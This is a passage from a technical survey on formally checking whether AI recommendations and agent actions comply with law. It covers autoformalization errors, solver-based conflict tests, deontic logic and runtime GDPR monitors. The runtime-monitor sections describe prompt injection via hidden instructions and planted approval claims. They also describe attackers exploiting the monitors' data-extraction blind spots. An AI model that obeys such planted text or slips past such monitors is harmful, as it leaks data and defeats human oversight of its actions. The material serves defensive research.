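Structural checks reveal little about whether a rule means the same thing as the sentence it came from. An earlier system from the NGAC-IR team ran five such checks, including one that confirmed every sentence appeared in the finished policy. When the researchers planted errors in correct policies, the checks caught only 9.2% of the errors. For example, a sentence might let a user see a patient's medical identifier, while the rule gives access to the whole record. The rule passes all five checks because it comes from the right sentence and has the right form.

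### Translating the rules back into English

Back-translation can catch errors of this kind. NGAC-IR translates each rule back into English and asks a language model whether the result means the same as the source sentence. In the test on 714 sentences, it flagged about 75 (10.5%) for human review, including 26 of the 31 with errors.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) describes a method that uses a solver to compare two formal versions of the same rule. A language model formalizes the rule, translates the result into English, and formalizes that English again without seeing the original. The solver then looks for a situation in which the two versions differ. If there is none, they are equivalent. If they differ, a language model identifies the step that went wrong and tries to repair it.

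The researchers tested this on 150 rules from Texas traffic law and 77 from the state's parks and wildlife code. They used a separate language model to measure how far the English back-translation had drifted from the original. After repairs, the rules that still failed the solver's test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, so a failure is a useful warning of drift.

A pass is weaker evidence, because both formalizations can contain the same error. Suppose the model wrongly formalizes the retention period as three years. An accurate back-translation will repeat the error, and so will the second formalization. The solver will then find the two versions equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient. The check in NGAC-IR is less exposed to this problem because it compares the back-translation with the original sentence, but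 it relies on a language model to judge whether they match.

### Agreement among repeated translations

Another method is to formalize the same text several times and see whether the results agree. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) generate ten translations of each text and use a solver to group the equivalent ones. They measure disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. If every translation counts equally, entropy is 0 when all ten are equivalent, about 0.69 when they split evenly between two groups, and about 2.3 when no two are equivalent.

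When entropy is low, the largest group usually contains the correct translation. As entropy rises, the correct translation may be in the second-largest group, and at high entropy, group size no longer reliably indicates which translation is correct. The researchers use these results to select training examples for a smaller model. Training raised the share of texts that the smaller model formalized correctly on the first attempt from 16% to 44%.

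Translations can also agree on the wrong meaning. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses a requirement that a payment service authenticate all requests. A model might translate this as a rule that accepts any valid credential, or one that requires a cryptographic certificate and a signed token that authorises payments. If the service must follow a card-industry standard that requires proof of payment-specific authorisation, the looser rule lets violations through. In a study of 20 security requirements at Amazon Web Services, experts found that choosing the most common translation produced an unsafe rule in five cases.

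Acar and Goldweber instead rank the candidates from strict to loose. They start with a strict candidate and move to a looser one only if a language model confirms that the extra cases the looser one allows still meet the requirement. All 20 rules chosen this way were safe, but the researchers confirmed at least three unsafe choices among a further 152 cases.

Erring on the side of strictness works for authentication but may not work for a legal duty with limits on both sides. A rule that banned deletion for six years would stop the bank from deleting identity documents too early, but it would also make the bank break its duty to delete them after five.

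### Wrong rules that return the right verdict

Test cases can help find such mistakes. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes examples that should satisfy or violate a constraint. A solver then checks whether the formal version accepts and rejects the right ones. In one case, the formalization required something to hold for at least one item instead of every item, and the error was found because the formalization accepted an example it should have rejected.

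But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Suppose the bank's coder writes three years instead of five, then tests the rule on customers who left two and six years ago. The rule correctly forbids deletion for the first and allows it for the second. But if a customer left four years ago, the bank will delete their documents a year too soon.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 950 formalizations that language models produced for 197 problems. Of these, 260 (27%) gave the same solver verdict as a reference version but were not logically equivalent to it. Typical errors in such formalizations include a reversed comparison and a missing requirement.

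The researchers then compared ways to detect these errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct formalization above a randomly chosen wrong one. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, no better than chance, because the verdict is the same for correct and wrong formalizations. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863. On a smaller set of 488 formalizations, the round-trip method scored only 0.578, which fits the concern that an error in the first translation can persist through the round trip.

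A language model that Singh and colleagues trained for the purpose did best, scoring 0.961 on the full benchmark and 0.955 without the test problems that had also appeared in its training data. It gives a probability rather than a proof, so it is better suited to choosing which rules a person should review than to approving them. The team included several Amazon researchers, so this result is not independent of ARc's developer either.

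Equivalence testing gives a definite answer if there is a second version of the rule to compare. For two rules *A* and *B*, the solver checks whether *A* can be true while *B* is false, or the reverse. If neither is possible, the rules are equivalent. Otherwise, the solver can supply a case where they differ. For the three-year and five-year rules, that might be a customer who left four years ago. A lawyer who can't read SMT-LIB can still say whether the bank may delete that customer's documents.

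This comparison also avoids penalising harmless differences in wording. In the NGAC-IR study, only 30% to 64% of outputs matched an annotator's rules exactly, although nearly all were faithful to the text.

### Deriving a second version from grammar

A second translation from another language model may contain the same mistake as the first. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible logical readings of a sentence, then uses a solver to check whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of them. It rejects a translation only after checking every reading the grammar allows. If it can't complete that search, it abstains.

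Allowing several readings matters because many sentences are ambiguous. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. The legal rule "Every branch must appoint a compliance officer" could require a separate officer for each branch or allow all branches to share one. FOL-Proof would accept either translation as grammatical, so a lawyer would still have to determine which one the law requires.

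The system was almost always right when it did not abstain. However, three of the four benchmarks consist largely of computer-generated reasoning problems, whose sentences are much simpler than a statute's. The system's logic also has no arithmetic, so it could not calculate whether five years had passed since a customer left the bank.

### What a proof covers

Lean, the proof assistant in the table above, can give a stronger guarantee that a checker follows its specification. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a formal specification of a policy, a program that checks actions against it, and a proof that the program matches the specification in every case. Lean verifies the proof, so people need to review only the specification.

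That review is essential because the proof doesn't cover the step from the policy to the specification. If the specification wrongly sets the retention period for identity documents at three years, a program proven to meet it will always let the bank delete them after three years. Catala has the same limit. Its designers proved that the core steps of its compiler preserve the meaning of the code, but this can't show that the programmer understood the tax law. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the policy faithfully represents what its author intended.

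Even a correct conclusion from a correct rule can mislead a reader. In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue that people often infer more from a logically valid statement than its premises support. For example, if a bank must keep a customer's identity documents, it follows in standard logic that the bank must keep her identity documents or her marketing preferences. A solver would confirm that statement, but a bank employee could reasonably take it to mean that keeping either one is enough.

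## Testing a recommendation for contradiction

The bank's checker now has formal rules and a list of facts. If both are correct, the remaining question is whether together they logically rule out deleting the former customer's whole file.

### The test for a conflict

Call the rules *K*, the facts *F* and the recommended action *a*. A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion holds in every situation where all the statements are true. The three verdicts can then be defined exactly:

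- Conflict: *K* and *F* entail that *a* is forbidden.
- No conflict: *K* and *F* entail that *a* is permitted.
- Undetermined: *K* and *F* entail neither.

A solver only determines whether statements can all be true together, so the checker has to run it twice. The first run adds the assumption that *a* is permitted. If that is impossible, *a* must be forbidden, and the verdict is conflict. The second run assumes that *a* is forbidden. If that is impossible, the verdict is no conflict. If both assumptions are possible, the verdict is undetermined.

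Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, applied the first of these runs to 87 enforcement cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. In one case, an insurer's capital was about 111% of its risk capital, which put it in the third of four capital levels. An insurer at that level avoids a penalty only if it has carried out a corrective plan and taken two further measures. This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out, so the solver found that the law, the facts and the assumption of no penalty could not all be true. The facts did not cover the two further measures, so the system left them open. A missing fact makes a verdict undetermined only if it could change the answer, and here the result was the same whether or not the insurer had taken those measures.

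The regulator had already acted in all of these cases. When the solver found no contradiction, the system treated that as a translation error and regenerated the rules until a contradiction appeared. This makes sense for coding decided cases, but a checker can't do it with a new recommendation because nobody knows the right answer yet. Enforcement cases also can't show how often the method would raise false alarms.

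If *K* contains only prohibitions, it can't establish "no conflict", because it never entails that an action is permitted. There could always be a further prohibition. The designer can add a statement that nothing is forbidden unless a rule in *K* forbids it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, call an act weakly permitted if the rules don't prohibit it and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it. With the added statement, weak permission is enough to establish "no conflict". This is safe only if the search found every rule that applies.

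An omitted duty needs a different test because there is no forbidden act to find. The plan conflicts with the law if *K* and *F* entail that somebody owes a duty and the plan reaches the deadline without fulfilling it. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) describes each obligation by its requirement, trigger and deadline. An achievement obligation requires something to be true at some point before the deadline, such as a tobacco shop's sign being on the wall before opening day. A maintenance obligation requires something to stay true throughout, such as a bank having the identity documents for five years. If the plan lists everything the shop owner will do, a missing sign is a conflict, but if the owner may do other things too, the verdict is undetermined.

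### Checking that the rules and facts are consistent

Before either run, the checker has to confirm that the statements in *K* and *F* can all be true together. If they can't, they entail every conclusion in classical logic, because no situation makes all of them true and the conclusion false. The solver would then report both that *a* can't be permitted and that it can't be forbidden. A checker that made only the first run would report a conflict for every recommendation, however harmless.

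Hsia and colleagues check the coded law for consistency before adding the facts of a case. This check finds rules that can never hold together, but it misses rules that clash only in some cases. Suppose the bank's coder formalizes the right to erasure without its exception for legal obligations. The rules on erasure and retention are still consistent on their own, because there might never be a customer to whom both apply. They contradict each other only when the facts of the former customer's letter are added, so the checker has to repeat the consistency test with the facts of each case.

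Facts can also contradict each other, as when the bank's customer database and its archive give different closing dates. In either case the verdict should be undetermined, and somebody has to correct the rules or the facts before the checker can test the recommendation.

### The erasure request, line by line

With the exception restored, the rules and facts are consistent, and the checker can test the recommendation to delete everything:

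1. The customer's relationship with the bank ended two years ago, and the retention duty lasts five years, so the duty still applies.
2. Her file contains identity documents, which the duty covers, so the bank must keep them.
3. Article 17 does not require the bank to erase them, because it makes an exception for legal obligations.
4. Deleting the whole file would delete the identity documents.
5. Deleting the whole file is therefore forbidden, and the verdict is conflict.

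The checker can explain a contradiction by extracting an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the statements that is contradictory by itself. A core is minimal if removing any one of its statements would remove the contradiction. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) finds a minimal core by deletion filtering, which removes each statement in turn and restores it only if the remaining statements are consistent. With *m* statements, this takes at most *m* runs of the solver.

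For the bank, the process might go as follows.

| Statement | Without it, the contradiction... | Part of the core? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has asked for erasure | remains | No |
| The file contains marketing preferences | remains | No |
| The file contains transaction records | remains | No |
| The file contains identity documents | disappears | Yes |
| The relationship ended two years ago | disappears | Yes |
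| The bank must keep identity documents and transaction records for five years | disappears | Yes |
| The recommendation is to delete the whole file | disappears | Yes |
| The recommendation is permitted (the assumption under test) | disappears | Yes |

The core leaves out the customer's request and her marketing preferences because they play no part in the conflict. The checker must do this filtering itself because *ProofPulse* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing software proofs, reports that cores from the widely used solver Z3 can contain unnecessary statements. The checker can then link each remaining rule to its source. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) does this for decisions about public benefits, so an appeal can cite the provision at issue.

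A minimal core can be an incomplete explanation. The core in the table omits the transaction records because the identity documents alone cause a contradiction. If the checker had tried removing the identity documents first, it would have dropped them and kept the transaction records. An employee who saw only the core in the table might save the identity documents and delete the transaction records, which would also break the retention duty. To prevent this, the checker should test each revised recommendation until no contradiction remains.

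A checker can also send the core back to the AI system that made the recommendation. Sarkar tested this on 77 puzzles about scheduling, seating and similar tasks, some of which had no solution. The weaker of two language models made up solutions to 79% of the impossible puzzles when it received only an error message, but to 7% when it received the core. The stronger model made up none with either kind of feedback. It also solved more puzzles by reasoning in words (98.7%) than by using the solver with cores (89.6%), mainly because it translated the scheduling puzzles badly for the solver. Cores may therefore help the strongest models only a little, although a legal checker would still need them to show a person why it found a conflict.

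### Finding a lawful alternative

The bank can resolve the conflict by deleting the marketing preferences now and keeping the identity documents and transaction records until the five years are over. No duty requires the bank to keep the preferences, and Article 17 requires it to erase them, assuming that one of the article's grounds applies. Deleting them is therefore lawful, since whatever the law requires it also permits. Keeping the whole file would also conflict with the law, because the bank would fail to erase the preferences.

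Hsia and colleagues have the solver find such corrections automatically. It keeps the law fixed and removes the violation by changing as few facts as possible, with every fact counting equally. In the insurer's case, carrying out the plan counts the same as raising its capital from 111% to 200% of risk capital, because each changes one listed fact, although raising the capital would cost the insurer far more. The bank's checker could even remove the violation by changing the date on which the relationship ended, so it should hold facts about the past fixed and let the solver change only the recommended actions.

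The verdict also depends on facts that may change or be missing.

| Relationship ended | Recommendation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | Delete everything | Conflict |
| Two years ago | Delete only the marketing preferences | No conflict |
| Two years ago | Keep everything | Conflict |
| Date unknown | Delete everything | Undetermined |
| Date unknown | Delete only the marketing preferences | No conflict |
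| Six years ago | Delete everything | No conflict |
| Six years ago | Keep everything | Conflict |

Without a closing date, the solver can find one situation where the relationship ended two years ago and deletion is forbidden, and another where it ended six years ago and deletion is permitted. The bank can delete the marketing preferences while somebody looks up the date, because the date doesn't affect them.

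The bank must delete the identity documents after five years, so keeping them then becomes a breach. A verdict of "no conflict" for keeping them therefore needs an expiry date, or the bank might rely on it for too long.

### Exceptions and priorities

In classical logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion, so a coder has to write every exception into the rule it limits. Defeasible logic, like the default logic behind Catala, keeps general rules and exceptions separate. Its ordinary conclusions are defeasible, meaning that further facts can defeat them. Guido Governatori and various colleagues have developed a version for obligations and permissions and applied it to compliance. A theory in this logic has three parts, which are the facts, the rules and a superiority relation that determines which rule wins when two of them clash. The bank's rules could look like this:

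```
r1: erasure requested, valid ground        => must erase
r2: protected record, less than five years => must keep
r2 > r1
```

To prove an obligation, the checker needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions are met. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must either fail to apply or be overridden by a stronger rule. The bank must erase the marketing preferences because r2 does not apply to them. It must keep the identity documents because both rules apply and r2 is stronger.

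New York's cash rule has an exception, which has its own exception, so coding it takes three rules, each overriding the one before. The second permits stores with a qualifying machine to refuse cash, and coding it as an obligation would require them to refuse it. Governatori and colleagues make the same point about a sign that allows U-turns at a traffic light. They suggest coding such permissions as defeaters, which are rules that block a conclusion without establishing the opposite.

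If nobody has stated which of two clashing rules is stronger, the logic proves neither obligation. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule bans vehicles and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Without a ranking, an emergency vehicle is weakly permitted both to enter and to stay out. A legal checker that treats weak permission as "no conflict" would approve either choice in the cases where the law is least clear. It should return "undetermined" when two applicable rules clash and neither is stronger.

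Defeasible rules also handle missing facts differently from the solver test. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act bans people from credit activities unless they hold a licence. Governatori and colleagues code this as a general ban, which a stronger rule overrides for licence holders. If the facts don't mention a licence, the logic concludes that lending is forbidden. The solver test would treat the licence as unknown and return "undetermined". The default is cautious here, but it reports a conflict when the file may just be incomplete. Nair and colleagues see it as an advantage that answer sets can fall back on defaults when a query is incomplete. That may be true for airline fees, but a legal checker should at least record which conclusions depend on a missing fact.

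### Duties that arise after a breach

A contrary-to-duty rule sets out what somebody must do after breaking another rule, without making an exception to that rule. Suppose the bank has deleted the identity documents by mistake, and a rule requires any bank that does this to report the loss. The reporting rule covers a narrower case than the retention duty, so software that always prefers the more specific rule might mistake it for an exception and conclude that the deletion was lawful. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that preferring specific rules can interfere with detecting violations.

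Standard deontic logic, a basic logic of obligation, has a different problem with these rules. It adds an operator *O*, where *Op* means "it ought to be that *p*". If *k* means that the bank keeps the documents and *r* means that it reports a loss, the bank's situation is:

1. *Ok*: the bank ought to keep the documents.
2. *O*(*k* → ¬*r*): it ought to be that if the bank keeps them, it does not report a loss.
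3. ¬*k* → *Or*: if the bank does not keep them, it ought to report a loss.
4. ¬*k*: the bank has not kept them.

The first two lines entail that the bank ought not to report a loss, and the last two entail that it ought to. The logic has an axiom that rules out such dilemmas, so the four lines are inconsistent, even though a person would see nothing contradictory in them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described this kind of puzzle in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a broken promise and an apology.

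Dropping the axiom doesn't help. The logic then allows the dilemma, but a single dilemma still entails that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the third line as *O*(¬*k* → *r*), so that the whole conditional is what ought to be true, removes the contradiction. But the new line follows from *Ok* alone, whatever *r* stands for, so *Ok* also entails that it ought to be that if the bank loses the documents, it hides the loss. This happens because the logic defines obligations by what happens in ideal situations, and in an ideal situation the bank never lost the documents.

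One proposed solution, from José Carmo and Andrew Jones, separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the bank ought to keep the documents and report nothing. Now that the documents are gone, it actually ought to report the loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and that the two obligations differ only in when they are in force. A checker could track when each duty is in force by giving it a start and an end. It would record the breach of the first duty and test the bank's next step against the second.

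Governatori and colleagues instead put the duties in a chain, using the symbol ⊗ for "failing that":

```
invoice => pay within 7 days ⊗ pay 5% interest ⊗ pay 10% interest
```

A customer who misses the first two steps but pays the 10% has complied with the contract. If the three steps were separate rules, the customer would have broken two of them. The chain suits a contract whose parties accept late payment for an extra charge. It suits the credit licence less well, where Governatori and colleagues put the ban on unlicensed lending first and the civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units second. Under that chain, a lender who operates without a licence and pays the penalty has complied to a lower degree. A checker that accepted this would approve a recommendation to break the law and pay the penalty. A checker should instead report a conflict whenever a recommendation fails the first duty in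 such a chain, and use the later duties only to work out what is owed after a breach.

### Choosing when no option satisfies every rule

An AI system that compares several plans can treat legal rules as hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy, and other considerations as soft constraints, which only rank the remaining plans. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a job-recommendation service that moves personal data between servers. The planner could choose between two datasets, two processing methods and two servers for each leg of the journey, which gave 16 plans. The legal checker rejected the eight plans that used one of the datasets, because users had not agreed to its use for recommendations.

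The system then ranked the other eight plans separately on each of six soft norms, such as using less sensitive data and avoiding transfers outside the EU. A voting rule used these rankings to choose the plan that won the most head-to-head comparisons. The winner came first on five norms and last on the sixth, which favoured less busy servers. If a server went offline partway through, the planner would produce new plans and the system would repeat both checks.

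If every plan breaks some rule, hard constraints leave no plan. That may be acceptable for the job service, which can decline to make a recommendation, but a moving car must always do something, and even stopping can cause a crash. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method developed at the company nuTonomy for self-driving cars that always ranks the available options, even if all of them are bad.

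In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. The rulebook also ranks the rules. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Suppose a car can either hit an obstacle or cross a double line into an empty lane. Crossing violates the lane rule more but the higher-ranked collision rule less, so the car crosses.

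If penalties are weighted and added up, enough small advantages can outweigh a serious violation. A rulebook ranks its rules instead, so no saving in journey time can justify an avoidable collision. The designer can also leave two rules unranked, such as those on obstacle clearance and lane boundaries. The rulebook then doesn't determine whether a route that passes too close to an obstacle is better than one that crosses a lane boundary. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful freedom for a car's engineers. But if both rules are legal duties, a checker should report that the law as coded doesn't settle the choice.

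Censi and colleagues suggest that the ranking would ideally come from national regulations based on public debate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, notes that priorities may vary with the situation, as when an ambulance on duty drives against traffic. The benchmark adjusts a default ranking by swapping priorities until the results best match people's preferences between sample journeys. This seems reasonable for passenger comfort, but people's preferences don't determine which of two laws prevails.

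The highest-ranked option can still be unlawful. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes a rule against crossing a solid line with an exception for carefully passing a stalled vehicle. A car that meets the exception breaks no rule. The survey also discusses necessary violations, in which a car breaks a traffic law to reduce harm because it has no entirely lawful option. The checker should still report a necessary violation as a conflict and add that every alternative was worse.

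An earlier decision can also leave a system with no lawful option. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car that is overtaking a long truck when it reaches a no-overtaking sign. Every step was lawful until then, but the car can no longer get back into its lane in time. A planner that had looked further ahead would not have begun to overtake. So a checker that tests each step separately can approve a series of steps that leads to an unavoidable breach.

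### How hard the check is to compute

The bank's check is easy for a computer because it concerns one action and the facts are known. Checking gets harder when there are many possible courses of action to consider. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues studied business processes that can branch but contain no loops. They treat as separate questions whether every path through a process complies with the rules and whether at least one does.

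| Question | Duties about single facts | Duties with "and", "or" and "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Does every path comply? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does at least one path comply? | Polynomial time for one unconditional duty, unknown for one conditional duty, NP-complete for several duties | NP-complete |

Polynomial time means the work grows at a manageable rate as the process gets larger. For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Even a single duty that is always in force can make the first question coNP-complete. The proof uses a process with a yes-or-no choice for each variable in a formula, so its paths cover every combination of values. A process with 20 choices has more than a million paths.

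These results affect what a bank can reasonably expect from its checker. Checking one proposed deletion takes little time, but checking that an automated procedure could never delete a protected record, whatever letters arrive, may take far too long unless the coder can express the duties as single facts. Finding a lawful plan can also be much harder than checking one. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, illustrate this gap with Sudoku, where confirming that a completed grid follows the rules is quick but finding the solution may require an exponential search. They name compliance checking as another area where such quick verification is useful.

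Ordinary cases may be fast even when the worst case is slow. Sarkar found that extracting cores added negligible overhead compared with a single call to a language model, although the puzzles were small. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) notes that a computer can draw all the conclusions of a theory in defeasible logic in time proportional to the theory's size. Still, a designer should set a time limit and have the checker return "undetermined" when a solver exceeds it, since an unfinished search doesn't establish whether there is a conflict.

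Explanations can be harder to compute than verdicts. *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations* (2026) considers credit decisions that further information can overturn. The explanations it studies are sets of an applicant's disclosures that are enough to keep the decision the same, whichever of the others are added. A computer can verify a proposed explanation for a rejection in polynomial time, but verifying one for an approval is coNP-complete, because any combination of the remaining disclosures might overturn the approval.

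## Checking actions as they happen

The bank's assistant only recommended deleting the former customer's file. Suppose the bank replaces it with an AI agent that reads the letters, looks up the files and carries out the deletions itself. One letter might lead to a dozen tool calls, any of which could break the law. The bank needs a runtime monitor, which checks each event in the agent's trace before it takes effect.

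### Why earlier events matter

Suppose the agent also sends marketing emails, and the bank relies on customers' consent to send them. If a customer opts in and later opts out, an email sent before she opts out is lawful, but an identical one sent afterwards is not. A monitor that examines only the calls to the email tool can't distinguish the two, because the text and recipient are the same. The art dealer's linked sales raise the same problem.

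Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can safely email a summary of a public document. The same call can leak secrets if the agent has also read a confidential file and a document in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of which events may have influenced which others, and passes labels from each event to those it may have influenced. If an email depends on a summary and the summary depends on a confidential file, the email is labeled confidential too. This catches indirect leaks, but the monitor can also block an email that contains nothing secret, because it counts any possible influence.

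Other rules depend on where data is. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that assist defence staff. The monitor splits each written obligation into conditions on place, time and the content of messages, checks them separately, and combines the results into one verdict.

### How a runtime monitor works

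Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, describe C-Trace, a monitor for four principles of the GDPR. It sits between the agent and its tools, and it handles each message or tool call in the same way:

1. It labels the event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address, and the purposes it serves, such as customer support.
2. It adds the event to the trace.
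3. It tests the trace against the rules.
4. It forwards the event, edits it or blocks it.

For example, if a refund request includes the customer's date of birth, the monitor can remove the date and retest the request. Blocked calls do not reach the tool.

The company supplies a short policy that assigns each tool a purpose and lists the data each purpose needs. In the policy for a shopping agent, the refund tool serves support, which needs an email address and an order number. The marketing tool needs only the email address.

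C-Trace keeps two traces. One records everything the agent attempted, for reviewers to read later. The other leaves out blocked events, and the monitor uses it for further checks. If the monitor used the full trace, it could treat a disclosure it had blocked as one that had happened.

### The four GDPR rules in C-Trace

| Principle | What the monitor blocks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Using personal data for a purpose that needs consent, without earlier consent | A marketing email to a customer who never opted in |
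| Purpose limitation | Using data for a purpose the company has not declared | An export of addresses to an analytics service |
| Data minimisation | A tool call with data that none of its purposes needs | A refund request that includes a date of birth |
| Right to erasure | Disclosing a person's identifier after their erasure request | Reading an address back to a customer who has asked for deletion |

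The consent rule in logical form is:

```
∀i, c ∈ C(e_i), π ∈ Π(e_i):
    processes(e_i, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt
        ⇒ ∃j < i: e_j = Consent(·, π, ⊤)
```

Here *e_i* is the *i*th event in the trace, *c* is a category of data in it, and *π* is a purpose it serves. The second line applies if the event processes that data and the company has not marked the purpose as a legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The third line then requires an earlier event *e_j* that records consent to the same purpose. The dot marks a field the rule ignores.

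Kahani and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who tells the shopping agent that he agreed to marketing yesterday and wants to sign up. The agent calls the marketing tool. The monitor blocks the call because the trace contains his claim but no record of consent, which only the application's own opt-in mechanism can create. If he was telling the truth, the block is a false alarm, but he can fix it by opting in again.

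As written, the rule accepts any earlier consent, even if the customer has since withdrawn it. Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019), cover withdrawal with a rule that looks like this in simplified form:

```
use(person, data) IMPLIES
    (ONCE legal_grounds(person, data))
    OR (NOT revoke(person, data) SINCE consent(person, data))
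```

The last line is true if the person has consented and has not since revoked consent. Unlike the C-Trace formula, this version also names the person, which could matter if one session involves several customers' data. But it ties consent to a type of data, not to a purpose. A complete rule would need to specify the person and the purpose, and allow for withdrawal.

None of the four rules would protect the former customer's identity documents. Kahani and colleagues say that a company can add exceptions to the erasure rule for legal obligations, but that rule controls what the agent discloses after a deletion, so the bank would also need a new rule against deleting the documents.

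### Testing C-Trace against simpler filters

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline's customer-service agent, an agent that handles medical records and one that signs up new bank customers. The first two came from example code published by OpenAI, the third followed a Stanford benchmark, and the researchers wrote the fourth. All four used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers set it up to carry out requests without refusing, so the results measured the monitor alone and not the model's own caution.

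The researchers tested each agent in 400 dialogues designed to induce a violation. Half of the dialogues opened with text from published collections of adversarial prompts. For comparison, the researchers also ran two filters that check each event with no record of earlier ones. One blocks every tool call that contains a sensitive field, such as a date of birth. The other is Microsoft's Presidio, which recognises personal data in text. The table covers the shopping agent's dialogues that opened with published prompts and gives the share in which a violation got through.

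| Violation | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing without consent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Undeclared purpose | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data | 100% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Disclosure after erasure | 96% | 90% | 96% | 0% |

The filters caught most of the unnecessary data but almost nothing else. The keyword filter also blocked at least 98% of the bank agent's lawful dialogues, because a bank needs a date of birth and an identity number to sign up a customer. Presidio blocked at most 2% of lawful dialogues for any agent, and C-Trace blocked none.

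Kahani and colleagues attribute the difference to C-Trace's record of the session. That explains the erasure results, but a filter could detect an undeclared purpose using only the company's list of purposes. The shopping agent's lawful dialogues were support requests, so a filter that blocked every marketing email would have matched C-Trace on consent in that test. A harder test would include customers who had opted in, and others who had opted in and later opted out.

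C-Trace let no violation through for any of the four agents, but Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the test's design guaranteed this result. The monitor received perfectly labelled events. A separate program then counted violations using the same trace and company policy as the monitor, so the monitor was bound to catch every violation the program counted.

As an independent check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the relevant GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed with the program on 88% of cases overall, including all the erasure cases but only 71% of the consent cases. The researchers attributed the consent disagreements to real ambiguity about when a message sent through a support channel requires consent. If the model was right in those cases, C-Trace blocked lawful messages and the test counted those blocks as successes. A small model's reading of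 the GDPR is weak evidence either way, but the disagreement shows that the 0% depends on one interpretation of consent.

### Errors in fact extraction

In practice, a program has to recognise the personal data in free text, and it will make mistakes. If it misses the email address in a marketing call, the monitor finds no personal data, so it doesn't apply the consent rule and lets the call through. Kahani and colleagues simulated such errors by removing data categories at random from the monitor's labels. In a separate test on lawful dialogues, they added categories that were not there. The table shows the worst result at each error rate.

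| Error rate | Violations missed when categories are removed | False alarms when categories are added |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |

Removing categories affected every rule except the one on undeclared purposes, which doesn't use categories. Kahani and colleagues conclude that the monitor's reliability depends more on extraction than on the rules.

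Real errors may do more harm than random ones. A program that doesn't recognise one country's passport numbers will miss them every time, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it. The purpose labels can be wrong too. C-Trace takes an event's purpose from the tool and from any purpose stated in the user's request. If the agent put an advertisement in a customer-service message, and the user's request hadn't mentioned marketing, the monitor would label the message as support.

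An attacker may also be able to add false events to the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules can draw finer distinctions by using more of an agent's history, but they then depend on content that an attacker can add to. For example, a document might contain the sentence "the customer has approved this payment". C-Trace protects against false claims of consent by accepting only the opt-in mechanism's records. But it identifies erasure requests from the customer's messages, so if it misses one, the erasure rule never takes effect.

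Some of the facts a monitor relies on are legal conclusions. Arfelt and colleagues point out that a monitor can verify that a company has claimed a legal basis for using data, but not that the claim would hold up in court. In C-Trace, the company decides which purposes count as legitimate interests, and the monitor accepts its decision.

### LeanGuard's trusted evidence

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is stricter about where its facts come from. LeanGuard takes them from a snapshot of the company's database and from its own record of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note about the customer's approval has no effect.

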